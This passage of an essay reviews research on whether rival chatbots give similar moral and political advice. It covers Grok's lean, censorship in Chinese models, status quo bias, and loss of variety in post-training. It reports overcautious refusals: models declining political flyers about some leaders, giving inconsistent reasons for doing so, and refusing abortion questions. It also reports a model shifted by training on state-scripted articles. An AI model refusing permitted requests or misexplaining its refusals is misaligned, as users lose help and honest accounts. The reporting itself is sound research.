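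All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including the standard trolley problem, where they all approved of diverting the trolley. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, breaking a harmless taboo, or torturing a prisoner to find a bomb. Madur selected these 21 because the models disagreed on them, so a low alpha was almost guaranteed, and it was 0.08, close to chance. Even if all 21 had split four to one, the smallest disagreement possible among five models, alpha could not have risen much above 0.2. The published averages imply that about 15 of them did split four to one.

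On a disputed scenario, someone who asked two of the five models would have seen them disagree a little under half the time. That is quite a good chance of seeing disagreement on the questions where it matters most. Thinking mode seemed to reduce this disagreement, raising average agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 of the ten possible pairs, though Madur made enough comparisons that this could be chance. Thinking mode also led one model to disagree with the other four on four scenarios that had been unanimous.

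The 79 unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Madur points out that the famous cases and the usual answers to them are almost certainly in every model's training data. The models may be repeating those answers. There were also no human verdicts to compare with the models' verdicts.

Everyday disputes are less likely to have a textbook answer. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested 13 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Human readers blamed the person asking in 53.6% of cases. When the models read and reasoned in English, their blame rates ranged from 27.5% to 54.9%, and 12 of the 13 were more lenient than the humans. Forum readers may be unusually harsh, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong, but a shared bias would produce the same pattern. A user could find a stricter adviser by trying several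 (Gemini's rate was 51.5% and Claude's 42.7%), but nearly all of them would judge her more gently than the forum would.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A second adviser that reaches the same verdict can still be useful if it gives different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts and reasons on 500 short items from ETHICS, the collection of moral test cases also used in the tests of market alignment. Seven models judged each item, as did three people from a pool of five. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. They agreed with one another on 91.2% of items, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other (88.1%).

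For some items, the people and the models also chose which moral principles were at stake from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and respect, and the other picks harm and keeping promises, the overlap is one third.

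On everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap in principles was 0.69 between two leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The last figure includes weaker models, and people overlapped little even with each other, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The overlap between leading models is more striking because the five people overlapped far less, despite their similar Central European backgrounds. Some of the variation among people may have been due to carelessness.

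People and models differed most clearly in how they judged excuses. In one item, someone is asked whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. Across all the excuses, the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, whereas people most often chose "irrelevant".

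In these cases, people cited keeping a promise more often than any other principle (26.9% of mentions). The models cited it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. If chatbots do the same when they give advice, the woman's five advisers could all overlook what she promised her mother. This is a guess based on a classification task, though, and the principles a model picks from a list may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

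### Six models and the Swedish election

Political tests of language models have usually relied on questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several of these tests, including one in which 76% of 43 models favoured the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race and another, covering 2,500 political statements, in which every leading model tested came out left of centre. But people usually ask chatbots to explain or write something rather than to answer a questionnaire.

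In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing an essay or a speech. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). Human coders had not finished a planned check of 540 texts when the results came out.

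With neutral requests, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the issues. GPT differed mainly by being more even-handed, with mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked the proposals differently from the rest. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, which works out at about 0.85 among the other five. It stood apart most clearly on migration, crime and gender:

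| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

These scores don't straightforwardly measure political positions. The other five models supported both a third legal gender and repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, which is an odd combination. The wording of the requests probably explains this. A "neutral" request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument in favour, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. Grok was also the most inclined to write purely supportive text, which could explain some of its high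 scores on deportation and prison, but not its score on the third legal gender, where it leaned against the proposal and the others leaned towards it.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), overstates the evidence that the models are in the political middle. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, with Grok about as close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The parties' positions could only be −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between one and two points from every party. All the measured distances fall in that range (1.45 to 1.92), so the models may appear to be in the middle just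 because they presented several sides.

The lean was also easy to override. When asked to argue against a proposal, every model did so at least 97% of the time, and when asked to argue for one, the models did so between 83% and 93% of the time. A user who knows there is another side can get any of the six models to argue it, so the default lean matters for users who don't know to ask.

### Plans that already exist

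Models can share a bias that is less obvious than a lean to the left or right. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), published in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested whether chatbots favour whatever is already in place. In one of their examples, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

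The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. So on at least 36% of the trade-offs, the advice depended on which option was already in place.

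DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping existing plans. That figure is an odds ratio; in plain frequencies, the chatbots did so about twice as often. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so consulting a rival would barely have helped. Asking the same chatbot the question the other way round would have exposed the problem. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes similarly suggests asking the chatbot for the case for doing something new.

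According to ScholarPeer's account, advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. There is some reason to favour existing arrangements, since people may have come to rely on them and change has drawbacks. A sensible adviser would mention those drawbacks and weigh them, but it is hard to see why they should decide a third of all trade-offs regardless of the subject.

Language models also endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question should have made the answer "yes". Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *OMIT the Action*, with 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one version of a scenario about a badly injured deer, a friend will put it down only if you ask. In the other, the friend will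 do so unless you intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should die ought to answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing regardless of what happens to the deer.

Eight models answered "no" to both versions on 6% to 55% of scenarios. Lee and colleagues call this bias pervasive, but random answers would give two noes a quarter of the time, so the rate alone is weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence is that seven of the eight models gave two noes more often than two yeses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave two yeses on 23% of scenarios and two noes on 6%. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family. Because this bias varies a good deal between models, unlike the one Wynes and colleagues found, a second adviser might well expose it.

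Neither bias is easy to distinguish from a tendency to answer "no". In the deer test, doing nothing always means answering "no", and in the wind-turbine example, both pieces of advice amount to a "no". The distinction makes little difference to the woman. If she asks whether to stop paying for her brother's treatment, and separately whether to start paying for a new one, five chatbots might tell her not to do either.

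### Telling good reasons from caution and bias

Counting verdicts can't show why models agree. Researchers learn more by changing one thing and checking whether the agreement survives.

Researchers can detect a bias by changing something that shouldn't matter, as the paired versions of the wind-turbine and deer scenarios do. If the models agree because of the reasons in the case, they should still favour the same outcome when the wording is reversed. If they all switch together, the wording was producing the agreement. This method only works when someone already suspects the bias. Reversing the wording would not reveal that models neglect promises, which is why Machidon and colleagues needed human judges.

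Caution needs a different test, because a provider's training may take effect only when a question looks sensitive. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas. Some versions stated the race and gender of the person affected, while in others the model had to work these out from a logic puzzle. Hiding the label raised the rate at which models turned against that person by 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate at which they turned in the person's favour by only 0.9. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles that the models had solved correctly. Some of the models' fairness therefore seems to have been a response to the label. However, GPT-4o and two other models became more favourable when the label was hidden, and the main results exclude one model because it mostly refused to answer.

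In the Swedish study, GPT's neutral texts were usually balanced, but when asked to take a side, it argued for a proposal 83% of the time and against one 98% of the time. So it could argue either side but was cautious by default. Other providers could easily adopt the same policy, and their advisers would then agree with each other because they rarely took sides.

Evidence for the good-reasons explanation has to come from a standard outside the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list the considerations relevant to 100 moral dilemmas, and compared the results with lists that philosophers had written for marking answers to the same dilemmas. The lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists. It would be unsurprising for leading models to often reach the same sensible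 verdict if they can all find most of the considerations that experts find.

That result is less impressive because even Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81.2%. Either nearly every model has this ability or the test is too easy. A long list of fairly general points might match most of what a philosopher wrote, and another AI model judged the matches.

When the three leading models in the same study simply answered the dilemmas, their answers scored only about 70% against the philosophers' lists, a result that matters more for advice. Zhu and Lazar reasonably argue that a good answer shouldn't mention everything. But someone who asks for advice gets only the considerations the model selects. If rival models select in similar ways, asking one of them to list everything relevant to the question may reveal more than asking another for its verdict.

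No one has run any of these designs on the 79 scenarios where Madur's five models agreed. A useful next step would be to write unfamiliar cases with the same moral structure, reverse the wording of half of them, and ask people for their verdicts and reasons too.

### Grok as a deliberate outlier

Grok is the closest case to a natural test of whether competing advisers are a stronger safeguard when one provider has its own agenda. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, says in the Chalmers press release that most companies seem to aim for inoffensive texts, but that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. If so, Grok differs from other models by design, and its owner may be steering people who rely on it alone.

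Grok's different answers can still help someone who also consults another model. On whether hospital and school staff should report undocumented migrants, the other five models averaged almost exactly neutral, while Grok mostly wrote in favour. A user who saw both would at least know that the question was open to argument, and exposure requires only that. Averaging the models' answers works less well because Grok is outnumbered. Adding it to the other five moves the average score for a third legal gender only from +0.83 to +0.61.

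Whether Grok also widens the range of considerations is unknown, because Bruinsma and colleagues scored which side each text took but not the quality or novelty of its arguments. On 50 of the 107 proposals, more than half of Grok's texts gave only arguments in favour. Someone asking for an essay may want that, but in advice it would be steering. The same applies to DeepSeek, which nobody describes as the outlier but which was similarly one-sided on 38 proposals.

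Grok may also differ less from other models than its reputation suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence, in which Grok falls in the left-leaning majority on some tests but is the only right-leaning model of eight on another. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a Grok model's labels for partisan television coverage matched human coders' labels about as well as GPT-4o's did, so any political lean it has doesn't affect everything it does.

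Grok looks ordinary on moral questions outside party politics. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) describes 29,134 choices that ten models from nine providers made between acts. The researchers rated the acts with a method like the one used for chess players, then averaged the ratings for five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity had the lowest average for every model, and authority had the highest for eight of the ten. Each of Grok's five averages was within five points of the average for all ten models, a negligible difference on this scale. Averages like these could hide disagreements about particular acts. Grok was also much more lenient than the human readers in the Reddit disputes, blaming the person asking 34.4% of the time.

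If Musk's changes explain the Swedish results, they therefore seem to have added variety on the subjects he cares about and little elsewhere. That variety is useful to a Swede wondering about deportation but does little for a woman wondering what she owes her brother. Even on politics, Grok may do little to offset the other models, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranks it as less persuasive than Claude, GPT and Gemini. Grok also supplies only one alternative. None of the six models in the Swedish study was especially close to the Left Party or the Christian Democrats, so a voter would have had to know to ask for either party's case.

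## Whether Chinese and Western models differ in values

A model built under another political system might offer an outlook that Grok and its American rivals lack. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers must register a public service before they launch it. By November 2025, providers had registered 611 services, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

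Comparisons so far show little sign that Chinese models have different values from Western ones. Madur's five models, which included the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, agreed on 79 of 100 dilemmas, and DeepSeek's profile on Swedish politics was close to Claude's. But many of those dilemmas are classics of Western philosophy, and a Chinese company has little reason to take a position on Swedish policy. Differences are more likely on subjects that matter to the Chinese government, or on which Chinese and American people disagree.

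### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged what the writer probably thought of the person. The researchers used this method instead of asking models for their opinions because answers to direct questions change so much with the wording.

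Buyl and colleagues found that American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in both country and prompt language, and the study found that each had an effect. Because each model rated its own text, some of the gap could also come from differences in how models rate praise and criticism.

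As a group, the Chinese models differed from the others mainly in being harsher towards critics of the Chinese state. Models from Arab countries differed more from the rest, and were less favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Someone looking for an unfamiliar outlook would have found Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, more useful than DeepSeek.

A model's country also predicts its views only roughly. Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning and was friendlier to China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu was serving its home market while Alibaba was competing abroad. If they are right, the Chinese models that foreigners are most likely to use may also add the least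 variety of views.

Buyl and colleagues think this variety could be healthy. They cite the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between outlooks, and they would prefer regulators to prevent monopolies rather than enforce neutrality. That is a good argument for having political advisers from several countries. It applies less to private moral problems, because a model's attitudes to politicians and activists may not show what it would tell someone about her brother.

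### Questions the Chinese state restricts

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that China's government is known to censor. When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

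The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when they didn't refuse. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was 8.3%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. In one inaccurate answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

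Pan and Xu considered explanations for the refusals other than censorship, such as weaker technology or gaps in training data. If these were the cause, the Chinese models should also have struggled with less sensitive questions about China, but on 30 such questions the gap was much smaller. Asking in English reduced refusals somewhat, though language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate, and that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

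### Surveys of general moral values

Chinese and American models look much more alike when the questions aren't about the Chinese state. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models from each country. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, respondents rate how well 36 statements describe them. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating can be justified. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

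All 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. In their similarity score, 1 means an identical pattern of high and low ratings and 0 means no relationship. On the World Values Survey, the models' average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. Calculated from the published estimates, the gap is roughly 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones. The gap appears even though the comparison with Chinese people used answers that the models gave in Chinese.

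A few questions account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment as more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans', and the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. This pattern is hard to explain by Chinese state control or Chinese public opinion.

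The gap on the moral foundations survey came from the care questions. Models from both countries rated statements about preventing harm highest, as Americans did, while Chinese people gave them only average ratings. Leaving out either loyalty or authority made the models' answers more like those of people from both countries, so the models matched both Chinese and American people poorly on these two foundations. This survey is a weak test of national outlook because the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

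Instructing a model to answer as a Chinese person changed little. On the World Values Survey, giving a model the nationality of the people it was compared with raised its similarity to them by about 0.04, as did using their language. Using a model from their country raised it by less than 0.01. For general values, asking in another language made more difference than switching to another country's model. Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals.

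Dilemmas between two worthy values also suggest that Chinese and Western models are similar. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues in which both groups of models had clear preferences. Overall, models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of cases, the long term over the short term in 84%, and the community over the individual in 72%. The 93% average leaves little room for Chinese and Western models to differ on truth and loyalty, but the 72% average leaves more room on the community and the individual. The preference for the community suggests that "American" is too simple a label for the models' values.

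Liu and colleagues compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models. They found unstable values in both groups and a persistent American bias in the Western models.

### Dilemmas about institutions and about friends

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested DeepSeek on institutional and interpersonal dilemmas. Six models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. The institutional dilemmas involved bribes, tax evasion, whistleblowing or civil disobedience, while the interpersonal ones included whether to deceive a friend. Powdthavee ran two studies, each comparing DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok.

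| Dilemmas and language | DeepSeek's average, first study | Western average, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional, Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 | DeepSeek stricter again |
| Interpersonal, Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 | No clear difference |
| Institutional, English | 2.71 | 2.94 | Slightly stricter, possibly by chance |

The only difference that clearly recurred was DeepSeek's strictness about institutions in Mandarin. Its greater permissiveness about interpersonal matters appeared in the first study but not the second, so that result is poor evidence of a distinct view of private morality. The comparison was exploratory and included only one Chinese model.

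Powdthavee attributes the strictness to content moderation aimed at subjects close to government. This is plausible, but DeepSeek did answer these questions, and its low rating for bribery could also reflect genuine disapproval of breaking official rules. Genuine disapproval should appear in English too, but the difference there was about half as large in the first study and uncertain in the second. The second study is also harder to interpret because both DeepSeek and GPT-4o declined to answer some of the institutional dilemmas in Mandarin.

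These studies mostly agree once their results are sorted by subject. Chinese models differ from Western ones on dissidents, leaders and, to a lesser extent, official rules, but differ little on sex, punishment, harm and honesty. The age of the models explains less of the disagreement between the studies. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, but the DeepSeek model they tested in 2025 still refused more than a third of their questions. Haslett and colleagues' models span the same years, and all of them leaned American. Their survey includes no models newer than 2025, so it would have missed any later divergence.

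The studies may also disagree because they used different methods. Buyl and colleagues found differences in free descriptions, while Haslett and colleagues found similar numerical ratings, but ratings could hide differences in the reasons a model gives. The Swedish study is some evidence against this explanation, because DeepSeek still resembled Claude on ordinary writing tasks.

### The language of the question

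A bilingual user could ask the same adviser a question in both languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested models on 12 values rooted in Chinese culture and found that answers to the same dilemma differed across six languages. In Powdthavee's first study, however, language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Both findings can be true if answers to particular dilemmas change in opposite directions, leaving the averages about the same. Rewording a question within one language can also flip a model's verdict, so a different answer in Chinese doesn't necessarily reflect Chinese values.

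Powdthavee's second study found a more systematic effect of language. Answers varied more between languages when a dilemma hinted at an institutional problem without naming it than when the dilemma was interpersonal. In some of these institutional cases, models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, possibly because people who live with unreliable institutions write about rule-breaking differently. But the main planned comparison, between hinted and explicit versions of the same dilemmas, was not statistically significant.

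The effect of language is much clearer for questions about governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected in a public collection of Chinese web text, the kind companies use for training. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of this material in the training data.

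Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an openly available American model, extra training on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democracy.

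Commercial models show the pattern that training on state media would produce. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, readers who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. When another AI model judged the answers to questions about China, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models also tended to portray governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues can't see how companies train their models, so they infer the link to state media from several kinds of evidence.

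This looks like a shared bias that no provider chose. A Chinese speaker who asked both ChatGPT and Claude about a political leader in Chinese would probably get two similarly flattering answers, and might take the second as confirmation of the first. Asking either chatbot again in English would be a better check.

Bladon and a co-author (2026) conclude in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. This may not contradict Waight and colleagues, because a model could absorb one lean from state media and acquire another in post-training. If companies in different countries give their models different leans in post-training, an adviser from another country would help to expose those leans, but it would not expose a lean that all the models had absorbed from the same text.

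### What Western models refuse

Western models also have limits on what they will answer. In Haslett and colleagues' surveys, three American models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Chinese models refused some questions every time, such as whether abortion is justifiable. Most of the five answered once the researchers gave them a nationality, so they seem able to answer these questions but refuse when asked for their own view.

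Western models also sometimes refuse requests to criticise authoritarian governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports tests of eight American models and two from DeepSeek. The researchers sent requests in English from Australia, asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit political criticism, such as Chile and the United Kingdom, and 34% of requests about places that punish it, such as Thailand and China. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against Thailand's king or China's leader, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

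The models' explanations for these refusals were unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about a leader in a freer country. A user could discover this inconsistency by asking the same chatbot about another leader. The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. Possible causes include deliberate restrictions, side effects of safety training and patterns in the training data.

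The difference was subtler when users asked for advice. When asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, models that gave an opinion were more likely to advise against it if the government was restrictive. They usually cited danger and legal risk, not approval of the government. Someone in Bangkok has good reason to want that warning, but she also needs to hear what the protest is for. An adviser that mentions only the danger steers her towards staying at home.

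### What each kind of difference gives a user

Two advisers can disagree because their moral outlooks differ or because of censorship. A different outlook gives the user reasons to consider. For example, an adviser that took family duty more seriously might tell the woman that her obligation to her brother doesn't depend on whether the treatment works. Such an outlook should affect its answers on many subjects, including ones no government cares about. Censorship affects only particular subjects, and it withholds information the user needs to judge for herself.

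Suppose a man is deciding whether to sign a petition for an imprisoned writer. If DeepSeek refuses to discuss the writer, he knows to look elsewhere, but if it answers and leaves out the reason for the arrest, he may not realise anything is missing. A Western model could supply the reason, so consulting both would protect him well, even though the Chinese model contributed no moral insight. The protection depends on which model he asks first, because someone who begins with the uncensored account gains little from the censored one except evidence of what a government wants to hide.

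Censorship could also help users if providers in different countries avoided different subjects, because each adviser could then answer questions the other avoided. The Chinese models Qwen and Kimi each answered every question in the values survey at least once, including the one about abortion. But so did Gemini and Llama, so a user whom Claude had turned away wouldn't have needed a Chinese model to get an answer.

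The woman's problem is private, and on private matters the evidence gives her little reason to expect a Chinese model to disagree with the five models she has already asked. A Chinese friend would probably tell her more than DeepSeek about how a Chinese family might see her duty to her brother.

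## Why separately built models come to agree

The woman's five advisers give similar answers even though the companies behind them build their models separately. Who could reduce this similarity depends on its cause. If models agree because companies finish training them in similar ways, a rival could finish its own model differently, but if they agree because they all learned from the same writing, the rival would have to find different writing to train on.

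Jiang and colleagues could not establish why the models they tested gave such similar replies to open-ended requests, because providers keep the details of their training secret. They suggested that the models might share training data or have been trained on text from other models. They also noticed that replies from OpenAI's GPT models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to resemble those from other companies' models. Many companies may have trained on GPT's answers, or GPT may just be a typical model.

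Controlled evidence therefore comes from open models, whose developers publish the model and sometimes its training data. Most of these models are much smaller than the chatbots people consult.

### Learning from the same web

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed developers' published accounts of their training data. GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also shared Wikipedia and collections of books. The evidence is old because companies stopped listing their sources after 2023, possibly in response to copyright lawsuits.

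It is harder to show that this overlap makes models agree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names it as a likely cause, along with similar designs, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and overlapping post-training, but it infers these causes from what the models have in common. Bommasani and colleagues ran a controlled test and found that small classifiers generally failed the same people more often when they were trained on the same sample. The difference disappeared as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population contain much the same information. A company could therefore avoid every document its rivals used and still build a similar model, if its own documents came from the same web.

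*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a political skew in three families of open models whose training collections did not overlap, so shared documents can't be the whole explanation.

### What a model prefers before post-training

A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. It continues a piece of text instead of answering a question. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already favour certain answers, and that post-training mostly brings these out.

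Fortier and colleagues began with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. A model learns first from examples of good answers, then from pairs of answers with the better one marked, and finally from rewards for answers that a computer can check. The researchers gave each copy the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, collected 50 replies to each request, and measured how similar each copy's replies were to one another.

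| Model | Similarity after example answers | After preference training | After rewards for checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues say that convergence comes before preference training, because the similarity score had reached between 87% and 97% of its final value after the first stage. The scale exaggerates this effect, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. If only similarity above 0.7 counts, the first stage accounts for more than two thirds of the final figure in the Olmo models but less than a third in the Tülu models, where most of it comes from preference training. This comparison is rough because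 the 0.7 comes from other models.

The table also has no column for base models, which need special prompting before they give usable answers. Fortier and colleagues studied them indirectly, through metaphors. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 ordinary example answers plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still tended to compare time to a river and doubt to a shadow. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the model's metaphors for that topic.

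Adding one training example with the favourite image raised that average to 69%. Adding one with a strange image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, and the model did not take up the strange images. But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor once the training data contained five to seven copies of it, so Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that this kind of training can amplify a preference but not introduce one. A company that wanted its model to say something unusual could easily supply seven examples in about a thousand.

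The most relevant result for rival providers comes from three base models with no post-training: Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. When simply asked to complete a metaphor, they gave fairly varied answers. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, their answers became much less varied. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Their most common metaphors for nostalgia differed (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

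Separately built models can share preferences before any company has trained them to be helpful, but it is less clear where those preferences come from. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text in detail, though a preliminary check found that how often an image appears there does not by itself predict whether models prefer it. They also suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining text contained more chatbot-style material. If so, some of a base model's apparent preferences may come from earlier chatbots. The evidence also covers only five metaphors, and nobody has shown that base models share views on moral questions such as what a sister owes her brother.

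### How much variety post-training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on the same scale. The researchers tested three versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and they measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage of post-training as a percentage of the base model's variety.

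| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Rewards for checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

This result and that of Fortier and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict because the base model was much more varied. A base model can produce many kinds of answer, and the helpful-assistant role selects a few of them. Fortier and colleagues put the model in that role with a short phrase, whereas post-training puts it there permanently.

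The choice of training examples greatly affected how much variety the models lost. Think was trained on two models' answers and lost more variety than Instruct, which was trained on a broader mix. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, and the broader examples restored about 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of that gain.

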